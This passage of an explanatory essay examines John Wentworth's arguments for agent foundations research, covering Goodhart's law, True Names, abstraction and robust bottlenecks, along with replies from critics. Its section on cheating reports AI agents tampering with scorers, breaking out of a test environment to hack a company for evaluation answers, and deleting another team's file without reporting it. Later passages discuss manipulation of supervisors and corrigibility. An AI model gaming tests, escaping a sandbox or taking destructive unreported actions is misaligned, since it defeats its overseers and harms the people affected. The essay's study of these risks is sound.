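# Robust bottlenecks: John Wentworth's case for agent foundations research

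## What the post set out to explain

Agent foundations is a branch of AI safety research in which researchers try to describe mathematically what agents, goals, world models and optimization are. Most of them do this to help with alignment, the problem of getting an AI system to pursue what its makers or users actually want. A system that doesn't do this is misaligned. In *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022) call goals misaligned when they conflict with human interests, and argue that very capable systems could learn such goals if developers trained them the way they train the best current models.

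Much alignment research studies existing AI systems, and agent foundations looks odd by comparison. In *Why Agent Foundations?* (2022), a short post on the forum LessWrong, the researcher John Wentworth grants that a newcomer will find some of the field's questions "weird" and "pseudophilosophical". These include what it means for some part of the world to do optimization, how an agent models a world larger than itself, how we "point" at things, and, in Wentworth's own case, how abstraction works.

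A rock rolling downhill and a bacterium swimming toward sugar both end up somewhere predictable, but only the bacterium seems to be trying. A theory of optimization should be able to tell the two apart from the physics alone. The question about pointing is how to make a goal refer to something in the world. A designer who wants a machine to fetch an apple needs the goal to refer to the apple itself, not to camera readings that look like one. The question about abstraction is which facts a mind can safely throw away, and whether a different sort of mind would keep the same ones. A tree, for example, is an enormous number of particles, yet people get by with a handful of facts about it.

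Some people in the field believe that nobody will make substantive progress on alignment without first answering questions like these. Wentworth writes that newcomers who ask why find fragments scattered over many posts and one explainer told entirely in metaphor. He wanted to give the reasons without the metaphor. The explainer, which he does not name, is almost certainly *The Rocket Alignment Problem* (2018), a fictional dialogue by Eliezer Yudkowsky on the website of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit. In the dialogue's world, nobody has worked out celestial mechanics. A sceptic proposes to aim a spaceplane at the Moon and let the pilot steer. A mathematician answers that no one can yet plot any path to the Moon, and would rather work out how an ideal cannonball could circle an airless Earth.

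Wentworth wrote the post for people who could not see why others thought foundations were needed, not for people who already held strong opinions against that need. He judged that it "mostly fails" even for its intended readers, because it gives abstract reasons, while the intuitions come from following the many routes by which researchers actually arrive at these questions. The post is therefore not a suitable reply to the best objections, but it would be unfair to fault him for leaving them unanswered. It has still become a standard reference, and LessWrong's *Agent Foundations* page lists it first among the posts on the subject.

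### Human ratings and the nail factory

Wentworth begins with an approach to aligning an AI that he calls the "obvious stupid idea". People label plans, actions or outcomes as good or bad, and developers train a system to pursue the good ones. He keeps the description loose to cover many set-ups, and suggests picturing reinforcement learning from human feedback. In a typical version, people score or compare a model's answers, developers train a second model to predict those judgments, and they adjust the first model until its answers score higher. Chatbot developers have used such methods for years.

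Wentworth sees two main ways for training on human ratings to go wrong. Raters make mistakes, and when they label something bad as good, training favours it, so the system gets better at whatever looks good to them. Even if raters never err, the system may learn a goal that matches their labels only in the situations that came up during training. He compares this to human evolution, where natural selection favoured people who reproduced, yet people use condoms. One can share these worries without any sympathy for agent foundations. Ngo and colleagues start from how engineers train neural networks rather than from the theory of agents, and they have similar worries about systems that deceive people to earn reward and systems that learn misaligned goals which carry over beyond training.

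Neither problem looks terrible at first, and Wentworth acknowledges that the system behaves about right in conditions close to training. He is alarmed because of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measurable proxy for what one wants stops being a good proxy once it becomes the target of optimization.

Wentworth's illustration is a Soviet nail factory. Planners reward the factory for the number of nails it makes, and within a few years it is making huge numbers of tiny ones, more like thumbtacks, which are little use for nailing anything. The planners then reward total weight instead, and the factory makes big lumps of steel. (Wentworth gives no source for the story, so it is best read as a parable.) In an ordinary factory, the nail count is a decent guide to usefulness because nobody has a reason to make absurd nails. Rewarding managers for the count gives them a reason to make nails that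 raise it but are little use. Rewarding weight fails in the same way, because nails can also be heavy and useless.

Wentworth's everyday example is food made for Instagram. Food that looks good usually is good, but this stops being true when cooks work hard on the look. Customers then get a milkshake made to look like a bouquet that is awkward to drink and tastes mediocre.

How badly a proxy fails depends on optimization pressure, or how hard a system searches for outcomes that score well on its target. A very powerful AI would search far more widely than factory managers, who try a few designs, so Wentworth expects proxies that seem fine now to break. He thinks some mathematical definitions, which he calls True Names, would hold under that pressure, and he presents the questions of agent foundations as a search for them.

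### MIRI and the embedded agent

MIRI's researchers had worked on these questions for years before 2022. *Embedded Agency* (2019), by Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant, surveys them and is still a good introduction. It compares two characters, Alexei and Emmy. Alexei is playing a video game. He sees only the screen, acts only through the controller and can hold the entire game in his head. He never has to think about his own brain because it is not in the game. Emmy is playing real life. She is part of the world she is trying to change, made of the same stuff and smaller than it, so she cannot store an accurate model of it. The world she is modelling also includes her own choices.

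There is a respectable theory of Alexei. It is AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal learner, which considers every computable environment and picks the actions with the highest expected reward. But AIXI is itself uncomputable, and so it could never be an object inside any of the environments it considers. Nobody has an equivalent for Emmy. Demski and Garrabrant divide the missing theory into four overlapping parts:

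- decision theory, or how to choose when the choice is itself part of the environment
- embedded world-models, or how to model a world that does not fit in one's head
- robust delegation, or how to make a smarter successor that still serves the original goals
- subsystem alignment, or how to keep an agent's parts from working against the whole

In one of their puzzles, an agent can take either a five-dollar bill or a ten-dollar bill. It cares only about money, knows its own source code, and decides by searching for proofs about what follows from each choice. With enough searching, an agent of a certain simple design will find a valid proof that taking the five yields five dollars and taking the ten yields nothing, so it takes the five. The claim about the ten is true only because the agent does not take it, since in logic a false premise implies anything. A result called Löb's theorem guarantees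 that the proof is valid, even though its circularity looks like a mistake.

### Bacteria and markets first

Wentworth was an independent researcher when Daniel Filan interviewed him for episode 15 of the podcast AXRP (2022). He said that he had followed MIRI's work for years and attended its summer fellows programme in 2019, but that biology and economics had already led him to the same problems.

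The biological example was *E. coli*. Biologists describe this bacterium as gathering information, keeping an internal model of its surroundings and making decisions, but they model it with systems of equations for chemical reactions. Molecules on the cell's surface detect whether the sugar concentration is rising or falling. The cell keeps swimming while the concentration rises, and when it falls the cell stops, tumbles and heads off in a random direction. This is enough to bring a whole tray of bacteria to a sugar cube. Wentworth argues that nobody knows how to start from the equations and recover the goal and the world model that biologists describe.

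Wentworth found a sharper problem in markets. Roughly, according to a family of results called coherence theorems, a system acts as if it maximizes expected utility if nobody can extract free money from it by trading. That means it acts as if it assigns a score to every outcome and aims for the highest average score, weighted by probability. Financial markets are extremely hard to extract free money from, so the theorems suggest that a market should have a utility function. Wentworth looked for it and found that economists had a theorem that even an ideal market need not have one.

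A market's preferences depend on its history. Suppose the traders in a market together hold 100 shares of Apple and 100 of Google, and after a period of trading hold 150 of each. If the traders who like Apple grew richer in that period, Apple's price will be higher relative to Google's than if the traders who like Google did. The market will therefore accept different trades in the two cases, even though it holds the same shares. The coherence theorems implicitly assumed that preferences do not depend on history in this way.

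This background explains his complaint about MIRI in *The Plan*, a question-and-answer post on his research priorities from December 2021. He argues that MIRI's researchers mostly asked how to design an AI with some desirable property, such as values that stay the same while it modifies itself, and treated understanding agents in general as secondary. He thinks this is visible in their proofs, because nobody curious about how *E. coli* makes decisions would start with an agent that proves theorems about its own choices. He says the same of MIRI's work on "tiling agents", which make copies of themselves. MIRI framed the problem as one proof system proving things about its successor. To Wentworth, it looks like a first model of evolution, to which one could add small mutations and then check the result against real organisms.

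Wentworth expects the general theory to be easier to find, because biology, economics and machine learning are full of agents to collect data from. He also expects it to be more useful, because a theory that covers bacteria and markets is more likely to cover future AI designs. He softens his criticism of MIRI by saying that it is a very mixed organisation, that its agent foundations team had been moving in his direction, and that he still considered it the best place for this kind of work.

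Filan objected that the AI people worry about may be much more like an ideal agent than like a bacterium, and asked why researchers shouldn't study the ideal. Wentworth answered that he does want a theory of the ideal, as the limit that real agents approach, but that researchers need evidence about that limit from real agents before they can write down the right mathematics. The market example supports his answer, since a real system exposed a hidden assumption in a theorem about ideal ones. The bacterium example supports it less, because it shows that a theory is missing but gives little indication of what that theory would be. Wentworth also assumes that cells, markets and neural networks all approach the same limit, which a general theory would have to establish.

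The tradition has since lost its institutional home. MIRI scaled back its alignment research in late 2020 and 2021 and turned toward communications and governance in 2023, according to its end-of-year update (MIRI 2024). Its June 2024 newsletter announced that the agent foundations team, including Garrabrant, would leave at the end of that month and continue independently. The people who do this work have also not settled what kind of work it is. Alex Altair was still trying to explain that in 2025 in *Agent foundations*, whose subtitle calls the field "not really math, not really science".

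### Two arguments in several posts

Wentworth made his case over several years, and it includes two arguments that are easy to confuse. *The Plan* contains an early version of one. There he calls abstraction "a common bottleneck" for several problems, including how to pick out an agent inside a larger system, whether an AI's notion of a tree matches the human one, and how to translate a trained network's concepts into terms people understand. He made abstraction his main subject because so many questions depend on it. He thought his programme had a better than even chance of working in time.

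In *Why Agent Foundations?*, published by late March 2022, Wentworth argues from Goodhart's law that robust definitions are needed. The word "bottleneck" does not appear in the post. He gives abstraction as an example of a foundational question and lists it among the concepts that need defining, but he does not claim that it matters more than the others.

*Plans Are Predictions, Not Optimization Targets* (October 2022) gives the full explanation of the phrase "robust bottlenecks". A robust bottleneck is a subproblem that blocks progress on many different plans, and Wentworth advises people in poorly understood fields to work on those instead of committing to a single plan. He says this is mostly how he had originally chosen to work on abstraction. He soon applied the advice again. By *The Plan − 2022 Update* (December 2022), he no longer treated learning human values as the primary target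 and had begun to take seriously corrigibility, an AI's disposition to accept correction by the people responsible for it. His daily research did not change, because he expected to need to understand abstraction either way.

*The Plan − 2023 Version* (2023) applies the heuristic most fully. Wentworth goes through several approaches to alignment and tries to show where each gets stuck on abstraction. He also discusses True Names, but uses them to answer people who think the world is too complicated for clean concepts to exist inside a neural network. *The Plan − 2024 Update* (2024) and *The Plan − 2025 Update* (2025) both refer readers back to the 2023 version for the plan itself. In the 2025 update, Wentworth still describes abstraction as the most robust bottleneck, but now limits this claim to plans that are "not-otherwise-doomed".

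Either argument could fail without the other failing. If rough stand-ins for human values held up well even when a powerful system optimized for them, the argument from Goodhart's law would be much weaker. But a poor understanding of abstraction might still prevent researchers from reading a network's concepts, so someone looking for shared obstacles would still have a reason to work on abstraction. If instead alignment did require exact definitions, but the promising plans had no important obstacle in common, researchers would do best to look for whichever definition their own plan needs, perhaps one of corrigibility, and abstraction would no longer take priority. The planning advice also does not depend on anything about AI. Wentworth's main example is somebody in 1940 who wants to build a solid-state amplifier, which does not involve Goodhart's law.

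## The argument from Goodhart's law to robust definitions

Wentworth does not number his steps in *Why Agent Foundations?*, but his case comes down to five claims:

1. Training on human labels teaches a system to make things look good, or gives it a goal that matches the labels only in training.
2. Both failures become severe when a powerful system optimizes hard for its target.
3. Some mathematical definitions, the True Names, withstand this pressure.
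4. Developers might align an AI without True Names, by luck, but they could not rely on that or tell in time whether they had succeeded.
5. Anyone who looks for the True Names that alignment needs soon has to define optimization, goals, world models and abstraction.

Wentworth argues this for a single training strategy, which he picked because its failures are instructive. He extends the argument to other strategies by saying that researchers "typically find" they need robust versions of some intuitive concepts. The argument would not apply to a strategy that needed none, and some of his critics think they have such a strategy.

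### Cheating in current systems

In Wentworth's extreme case, a system that makes things look good produces a "Potemkin village world", which would look amazing to the labellers and have nothing behind the facade. It might not even contain living people, since happy people still sometimes do things that a labeller would mark down. Nothing like this exists, but milder cases, in which an AI scores well without doing the task properly, are common. Researchers call this reward hacking. For example, the Ukrainian news article *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (InternetUA, 2026) reports that in July 2026 a group of OpenAI agents broke out of a test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face to look for the answers to a cybersecurity evaluation.

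The best current comparison between models is the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security startup Gray Swan launched in December 2026. It gives the share of runs in which each of 20 models cheated on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. Cheating includes tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that undermines it, and crossing a boundary (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, while Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0%, Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%, and Gemini 3.8 Flash, at the far end, in 62.8%. In one scenario, Gray Swan asked an agent to free up space in shared file storage. The agent deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using, and finished without filing a report.

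These figures support the claim that trained systems still exploit the gap between a score and the work it stands for, but they give less support to the claim that the problem gets worse as systems get more powerful. The models that cheated least are among the most capable available, and their developers got the rate that low without a mathematical definition of honest work. However, Gray Swan tests ordinary tasks, where a tester can recognise the cheating, while Wentworth worries about systems that search so widely that they find tricks no tester has thought of. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) treats the cheating rates in its own evaluations as lower bounds because its automated monitor may miss some cases. Gray Swan's rates could be too low for the same reason.

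The cheating rates do not test whether small-scale cheating predicts worse behaviour when the stakes are higher. The headline of Cawley (2026), *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, expresses the view that it does. An Anthropic study from August 2026, which InternetUA also mentions, provides some evidence for this view. It found that models which learned to cheat during training went on to more serious misbehaviour.

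### Zero correlation and zero information

Wentworth uses an example from secure electronics to dispute the common suspicion that every measure is an imperfect proxy and will therefore always fail under Goodhart's law. Engineers worry that a device leaks its internal signals by radio, so they design it to have zero correlation between those signals and its radio emissions. An adversary later recovers information anyway by using fourth-order statistics, which measure patterns in products of four signal values, while correlation uses only products of two.

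A small case shows how this can happen. Let the internal signal X be −1, 0 or 1 with equal probability, and let the radio signal be Y = X². The average of X is 0. The average of XY, which is X³, is also 0, so the correlation is zero. But an adversary who receives Y = 0 knows that X is 0, and one who receives Y = 1 knows that it isn't. Mutual information, the number of bits that one variable reveals about another, picks this up. Since X completely determines Y, it equals the entropy of Y:

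I(X;Y) = H(Y) = ⅓ log₂ 3 + ⅔ log₂ (3/2) ≈ 0.92 bits

The signal X contains only log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58 bits, so a device that passes the correlation test reveals more than half of the information in X.

Suppose the engineers instead reduce the mutual information to zero. Then X and Y are independent, so the probability of each internal signal is the same whatever the adversary receives. Analyzing Y doesn't help the adversary, because I(X;g(Y)) ≤ I(X;Y) for any function g. In this sense, the definition holds up under any amount of optimization pressure.

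One commenter under the post called the example "flat out wrong", because an adversary may observe more than the radio signal. Let A and B be independent fair bits, and let C = A xor B, which is 1 when they differ and 0 when they match. Each pair has zero mutual information. But anyone who knows both B and C can work out A, so I(A;B|C) = 1 bit. If A is a private key, B the radio signal and C the electricity use, then neither leak alone reveals anything about the key, but the two together reveal all of it.

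The arithmetic is right, but it doesn't break the definition. The engineers mistakenly left out the electricity meter. They should have required zero mutual information between the key and everything the adversary can observe taken together, and the design fails that requirement because I(A;B,C) is 1 bit. Another commenter says a secure design can fail because its designers overlook a channel, such as vibration or magnetic coupling, or because they overlook a way to exploit a channel they know about. A True Name deals with overlooked exploits, but it only helps designers think about where to look for overlooked channels. This commenter thought the strategy was "kind of sunk" if it was supposed to give complete protection against unbounded optimization.

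Wentworth treated his definition of a True Name as provisional too. He first wrote that the formulation must be "sufficiently precise", but changed this to "robust" after a reader pointed out that True Names seem very general rather than precise. He also agreed that surviving optimization may be only a sufficient condition. Elsewhere in the post, he describes a True Name as a formulation that generalizes as intended. He proposes testing for this by showing, through both proof and experiment, that whatever satisfies the definition also has the other properties people expect of the concept. Force, temperature and probability were once vague intuitions too, but their definitions now pass this test.

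### Approximate proxies

A commenter, TLW, objected that nobody can confirm that mutual information is zero. Two independent fair coins, each flipped three times, may both come up heads, heads, tails. The mutual information estimated from that sample is 0.92 bits, although the true value is zero. TLW added that exact zeros don't occur in physical systems, because once something causes a correlation, other influences will almost never cancel it exactly.

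Wentworth answered that a proxy doesn't have to be exact. Let U be what one really wants and V the proxy, and suppose that they never differ by more than ε, so |U − V| ≤ ε for every option. Let v be the option with the highest V, and u the option with the highest U. Then:

U(v) ≥ V(v) − ε ≥ V(u) − ε ≥ U(u) − 2ε

The first and last steps use the fact that U and V are close. The middle step holds because v has the highest V. So someone who maximizes the proxy loses at most 2ε of what they want, however hard they optimize. For example, if a score is never off by more than one point out of a hundred, the loss is at most two points.

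Goodhart's law therefore applies only when a proxy is badly wrong somewhere, as the number of nails is when the nails are tiny. Wentworth concludes that the problem is that the proxy fails to generalize, not that it is approximate.

The proof is sound, and it shows that not every error is fatal. But it requires the error to be small for every option the system could find, including options nobody has imagined, and this is hard to guarantee. Small errors can also add up, so the ε in the proof has to cover the whole period of use. For example, a leak of a thousandth of a bit per transmission looks negligible, but 128,000 transmissions could in principle give away a 128-bit key.

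TLW replied that a finite sample doesn't guarantee an approximation of mutual information either. Wentworth compared this to the halting problem. No method can decide for every program whether it will stop, but programmers still write software that avoids infinite loops. TLW answered that programmers can read their code, while people know physical systems only through samples of their behaviour. A third commenter said real engineering falls between these two cases, because engineers know a good deal about how hardware works, and a thick enough lead wall will bring a radio leak within tolerance. That seems right for radios, but a large neural network is harder because its developers can read every number in it without knowing what most of them do.

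### Getting there by luck

Wentworth concedes that people sometimes solve such problems without the mathematics. Competitive markets and reputation systems got manufacturers to make good nails long before economists had robust theories of either. The one-time pad, a cipher that combines each bit of a message with a random bit of a secret key, seemed obviously secure before anyone could prove it. (It works by the xor arithmetic above, since the coded message reveals nothing to anyone who lacks the key.)

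He argues that it is unwise to depend on this. People also got markets and encryption wrong, repeatedly and often disastrously, because it is hard to see which parts of a working system are essential. In AI, the failures he worries about look fine at first, so developers without a True Name might discover their mistake too late. This also answers a commenter's question about why alignment researchers need True Names when other machine learning researchers do well with loose talk of "agents" and "rewards". Most of those other researchers can see when their system fails, and try again.

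Wentworth also says the world provides "lots of evidence" that nobody will stumble on a solution, but he leaves that evidence for another post. So although he gives a good reason why a lucky solution would be hard to recognise, he gives hardly any reason to think one is unlikely.

Another commenter rejects the choice between luck and True Names, and argues that the methods needed depend on an unknown quantity, roughly how early and how sharply AI systems come under pressure to resist correction as they get more capable. If it is zero, ordinary training produces aligned systems by default. If it is effectively infinite, only foundational insights will work. In between, developers need better and better practical methods for overseeing AI systems and catching bad behaviour. This framing of the disagreement is better because it allows evidence to count by degrees. The large differences between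 models in Gray Swan's results suggest that practical methods help a lot at present levels of capability, but the results don't show how steeply the difficulty rises after that.

### What it takes to want an apple

A reader who accepts the need for robust definitions might still expect the search for them to lead to ethics. One commenter could see why goals would matter, but not why anyone should study world models or embedded agents like Emmy, and Wentworth replied with a dialogue.

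A philosopher begins, "Imagine that Alice and Bob both want an apple", and an alignment researcher interrupts to ask what wanting is. The philosopher suggests a utility function. The researcher tries to write this as a program and asks what the function takes as input. The standard answer is variables in Alice's and Bob's world models, which are probability distributions that they update as they learn. But nothing in that mathematics makes one of the variables correspond to an apple rather than to a pattern in Alice's own senses. This is the question about pointing, and the researcher also has to ask what an "actual apple" is.

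A reader objected that the researcher is being pedantic, since one could define an apple as an object with a single property, its owner, and give Alice a point when the owner is Alice. That works in a toy program, where the programmer has already decided what the apples are. But a robot has only its sensor readings, and something in its design has to determine which patterns in them count as an apple. The dialogue shows that even a simple goal about the world raises these questions, but not that people must answer them in mathematics before building a machine that fetches apples. Engineers could train a network to do it without defining anything.

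Wentworth still wants the mathematics because he thinks definitions support one another. He imagines somebody in 1665 trying to define force. They could measure it by the stretch of a spring, but would have little reason to think that the measurement would still make sense elsewhere. Confidence came from the relation between force, mass and acceleration, which held in experiment after experiment. Researchers could have similar confidence in a definition of goals if it had robust relations to definitions of world models and optimization.

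### Nails, cells and messy values

Wentworth allows that human values might have no True Name, and suggests looking instead for a "pointer", something simpler from which the right values could be generated automatically. Charlie Steiner doubted that even the pointer would be clean. He regards some of his own intuitions as his real values and others as biases, and says he draws the line in a very messy way.

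Wentworth answered with the example of nails. What makes a nail valuable is fairly complicated, but a competitive market in which buyers track makers' reputations will produce valuable nails, and economists can describe such a market with clean mathematics. He says most people before the mid-20th century would have expected markets to be inherently messy. He had once made the same mistake about biology. As an undergraduate, he told his advisor that some of their research goals were unrealistic because cells are too messy, but he later decided he had been completely wrong. In his view, things look messy until someone finds the right concepts, so apparent messiness is weak evidence that something is inherently messy.

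Steiner replied that markets produce good nails only in conditions close to the present ones, and fail if a factory owner is too clever or technology changes too much. Wentworth agreed that the pointer has limits, but said that people can use the theory of efficient markets to find them, for instance when an owner is smart enough to get around the market. This concession weakens his argument more than he admits, because a True Name is supposed to survive strong optimization, and an owner who outsmarts the market is optimizing strongly. The example does show that people can use a theory to predict where it will break down, which the Soviet planners had no way to do. Steiner also pointed out that understanding a cell is different from having a target that is safe to optimize, and the biology example doesn't show how to get from one to the other.

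Wentworth and Steiner nearly agreed on where they differ. Some structure is hard for people to use now. Wentworth expects it to be easy to use once somebody works it out, while Steiner thinks some of it may be beyond human brains. Wentworth said one possible test is whether many smart people with strong incentives look for a clean definition and fail, but he thinks too few people have the skill for such failures to be strong evidence yet.

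Steven Byrnes, another alignment researcher, raised a different problem in the same thread. It is easy to point at a person's preferences by saying "Steve's preferences right now", but someone still has to decide what an AI should do with them. His preferences come from his genes and about 38 years of experience, and they are partly inconsistent, easy to manipulate and unreliable in unfamiliar situations. If the AI follows his present preferences, it inherits their contradictions. If it aims for whatever he will approve of afterwards, it has a reason to brainwash him. Another commenter suggested that the AI look for actions that both the present and the future person would accept, then noticed that a series of reasonable-looking steps could still turn someone into a very different person.

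Byrnes said he had low confidence in all this, but it is the better objection. Nail buyers know roughly what they want before they go to market, so Wentworth's example leaves out the part of the problem that Byrnes finds hardest.

### Corrigibility as a substitute

Wentworth listed corrigibility as something to define in place of human values. Four years later, in *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)* (May 2026), Byrnes argued that corrigibility probably has no True Name either, or none that would help with alignment.

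A corrigible AI must not talk its supervisors out of correcting it, so a definition of corrigibility has to distinguish manipulation from honest advice. Byrnes thinks people draw this line using an intuitive picture of free will. If Bob lies to Ahmed about what a button does and Ahmed presses it, people trace the act back to Bob's will and say Bob manipulated Ahmed. Manipulation is a simple idea within that picture, but the picture wrongly treats a person's will as uncaused. An AI that understood people very well would see that all their desires have earlier causes, including its own remarks, so the line between advice and manipulation would mean less and less to it.

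Byrnes goes through the proposed replacements and finds that each puts the line in the wrong place:

- An AI could avoid changing what people want, compared with what they would want if it did nothing. But true information changes what people want too.
- An AI could give information without caring what people conclude from it. But a good teacher has to care whether the student understands.
- One could define an agent as something whose results are easier to predict than its actions. But a person brainwashed into loving paperclips, who then makes clever plans to get them, still fits the definition.

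The first comment under the post defends the idea that corrigibility has a True Name. Its author, whom other participants call John, is almost certainly Wentworth. He argues that a general intelligence solves a problem by splitting it into smaller ones. If the part working on one subproblem could take over the parts working on others, the whole system would stop functioning. He concludes that any strong AI must have some way to stop its parts from manipulating one another, and that there may be one natural way to do it. He calls the argument "frustratingly non-constructive", because it gives no hint of what the definition would be.

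Byrnes answers that human minds don't consist of separate parts like these. People work on one thing at a time and keep the larger goal in the background. John replies that they often lose sight of it. Even if John is right, the parts of a single system serve a goal that is already fixed, whereas the people supervising an AI are still working out what they want. Byrnes is worried about the second case, and a rule that keeps the parts working toward a fixed goal might not cover it.

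### Values that do the steering

Alex Turner, who studies how trained systems form values, disputed a different part of the argument in November 2022. He accepts that an AI which searches for the plan with the highest score will exploit any flaw in the scoring, but he denies that an AI needs to work that way. In his account, values influence decisions when certain situations activate them. They guide a mind's search for plans, but the mind doesn't search for the plan that would activate them most strongly.

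Turner gives the example of a mother who wants her son to work hard at school. If she makes him care about her evaluation of his work, he has a reason to look for ways to fool her, and her judgment has to withstand every trick he can think of. He has no such reason if she gets him to care about working hard instead. Similarly, an AI that wanted diamonds could foresee that fooling itself would lead to fewer diamonds, so it would avoid plans that involved fooling itself. Turner is fairly confident that nothing in his own brain computes a True Name for his values, and he doesn't think he needs one.

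This is a serious challenge to the claim that imperfect proxies become disastrous under optimization pressure, because the 2ε proof and the nail factory both concern someone who picks the option with the highest score. It is a weaker challenge to Wentworth's other worry, that training gives the system the wrong goal. An AI with slightly wrong values would act on those values and protect them. One critic made this point in reply, arguing that giving an AI exactly the right values is as unrealistic as building a perfect evaluator, and that it isn't obvious which would work better in practice. Turner answered that the values needn't be perfect, and that an AI with the critic's present values would probably do about as well as one with the values the critic would reach after ideal reflection.

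Turner's own example suggests how much error is tolerable. A person who stops salivating at the word "candy" still values candy. But if someone replaced that person's concept of candy with the concept of a flower, the person would start eating flowers when hungry. Turner concludes that the central concepts have to survive "to some tolerance". He therefore needs the AI's concepts to match human ones reasonably well. This is a much weaker requirement than a True Name, but it still depends on how minds form concepts.

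## Choosing problems that block many different plans

Turner and Wentworth disagree about how to build a safe AI, but both need to know how minds form concepts. Wentworth looks for this kind of overlap when choosing what to work on. In *Plans Are Predictions, Not Optimization Targets*, he explains why by comparing a high-school student who wants to be a doctor with someone in 1940 who wants to build a solid-state amplifier.

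The student plans to go to college, then medical school, then complete a residency. Many people have become doctors this way, so the student can try to finish each step. The inventor, working in 1940, wants to strengthen electrical signals using a piece of solid material, as transistors later did, but nobody knows the steps yet. The existing theories don't work, and the first attempts have failed because of wrong assumptions that are hard to identify, so the inventor can be sure of little except that there will be surprises. Wentworth calls such a field preparadigmatic, which means that its researchers have not yet agreed on their questions, methods or basic concepts.

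Wentworth advises an inventor to imagine several ways that an amplifier might come about, and to treat each as a prediction of how things could go. Even if the inventor thinks one is more likely than the rest, they should find out what would block most of the plans and work on that, rather than put all their effort into making that one prediction come true.

In the inventor's place, Wentworth would make sure he could build prototypes quickly, including with strange materials, and would look for ways to see the electric fields and charges inside them. Whenever a prototype behaved oddly, he would work out which variables he had to control to reproduce the behavior. Then he would look for models that explained many of the results at once. He thinks this might have drawn attention to high-purity silicon, dopants (impurities added on purpose), or the surfaces where different materials meet, all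 of which turned out to be crucial. But he chose these strategies in hindsight and doesn't look at how the people who built the first transistors chose their problems, so the example clarifies the method without giving much evidence that it works.

### Bottlenecks, steps and useful skills

A subproblem is a bottleneck for a plan if the plan can't succeed until somebody solves it, even when everything else goes well. The more plans with different assumptions it blocks, the more robust a bottleneck it is. Wentworth puts this less formally, but he also treats robustness as a matter of degree.

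The entrance exam for medical school is a bottleneck, but not a robust one, because it only blocks plans to become a doctor. If the student loses interest in medicine, the preparation is mostly wasted. Something that every plan requires isn't necessarily a bottleneck either. Every plan for an amplifier requires electricity, but inventors already have it. A subproblem that blocks eight plans out of ten is a robust bottleneck, even though the other two plans don't require solving it.

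Robust bottlenecks are harder to separate from generally useful skills. One commenter was reminded of the essayist Paul Graham's advice to "stay upwind", which compares a young person to a glider pilot who has no engine and should keep good landing places within reach. Graham tells a student choosing between mathematics and economics to choose mathematics, since mathematicians can easily move into economics but economists can't easily move into mathematics. Mathematics keeps options open, but that doesn't mean the student's plans would fail without it. Another commenter restated Wentworth's advice as starting with whatever subgoals help on the most paths, which loses this distinction.

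Wentworth is partly responsible for the confusion. Quick prototyping would help almost any inventor, and he says that a student who took his advice would probably study something "more robustly useful than pre-med", which is very close to Graham's advice. The difference between helping plans and blocking them matters because many things are useful for many plans. To justify spending years on a theory of abstraction, he needs the stronger claim that plans get stuck without one.

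He also varies how many plans a bottleneck must block. Usually he says "many" or "a wide variety", but *Plans Are Predictions, Not Optimization Targets* ends by telling readers to look for bottlenecks "to all of them", which would disqualify a bottleneck if even one plan avoided it. The 2025 update to *The Plan* covers only plans that are "not-otherwise-doomed". This restriction is reasonable in principle, since removing one obstacle doesn't help a plan that will fail anyway, but it can greatly change how many plans count.

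### Plans that nobody has thought of

The method depends on an inference that Wentworth states most clearly in the 2023 version of *The Plan*. If a subproblem blocks many of the plans we have thought of, it is more likely to block the ones we haven't, including whichever path events actually take.

A toy calculation, which is not Wentworth's, gives a feel for how strong this inference is. Laplace's rule of succession estimates how likely something is to happen next time, given that it happened in *s* out of *n* comparable cases and that we knew nothing about its frequency beforehand:

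(s + 1) / (n + 2)

If a subproblem blocks all five plans examined, Laplace's rule of succession gives a probability of 6/7, or about 86%, that it blocks the next one. If the five plans are variants of one idea, they count as a single case, and the probability is 2/3, or about 67%. The rule gives 1/2 before any plans are examined, so slightly more than half of the increase from 50% to 86% comes from the plans being distinct ideas.

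Leaving out doomed plans raises the estimate that the same rule gives. In 2023, Wentworth described three very different paths on which he thought abstraction was a bottleneck. The 2025 update to *The Plan* mentions "half a dozen" common ideas that abstraction doesn't seem to block, and says they are all doomed. If we leave out those six, abstraction blocks three plans out of three and the rule gives 4/5, or 80%, compared with 4/11, or about 36%, if we count them and it blocks three out of nine.

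So a lot depends on whether the six ideas are doomed. Wentworth thinks they are partly because of his argument from Goodhart's law against training on human ratings, so he uses one of his two arguments to decide which plans to count in the other. Anyone who thinks approximate ratings will be good enough to train on should put some of the six back on the list.

Laplace's rule also assumes that the listed plans are a fair sample of all possible plans, which they probably aren't. People tend to think of plans that resemble ones they already know, and a plan may be hard to think of because it avoids the usual obstacles. A problem that blocks several dissimilar plans is still a better choice than one that blocks a single plan, but a researcher who wants to improve the odds should look for plans that differ from those already listed, not just add more plans to the list.

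### A change of target

Wentworth offers two pieces of evidence that abstraction is a robust bottleneck. One is that his research agenda barely changed when he decided in 2022 that corrigibility was probably a better target than human values. He had reached that view after reading recent work by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI. The change made him care slightly less about what form values take in different minds, and slightly more about which procedures those minds use to pursue them.

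The December 2022 update to *The Plan* explains the change and is more cautious about it. Wentworth had ignored corrigibility because the usual lists of requirements looked to him like a "grab-bag of tricks", and because he thought an AI with human values would be somewhat corrigible anyway, since people want it to be. In conversation, Yudkowsky argued that if people value corrigibility, then anyone who wants to specify human values has to solve the mathematical problems of corrigibility too. Wentworth came away thinking that corrigibility might be a coherent concept, though he wasn't convinced. He decided that researchers should find out which targets an AI's own concepts can express before choosing one.

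This explains why the agenda survived, but also makes its survival weak evidence. If the problems of corrigibility are part of the problem of human values, the two targets are more like variants of one idea than independent plans. Wentworth was also judging the relevance of his own work, which is hard to do impartially. A tougher test would be to drop an assumption both plans share, such as that developers will read an AI's concepts and point the AI at one of them, and see whether he still needed a theory of abstraction.

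### Researchers who converged

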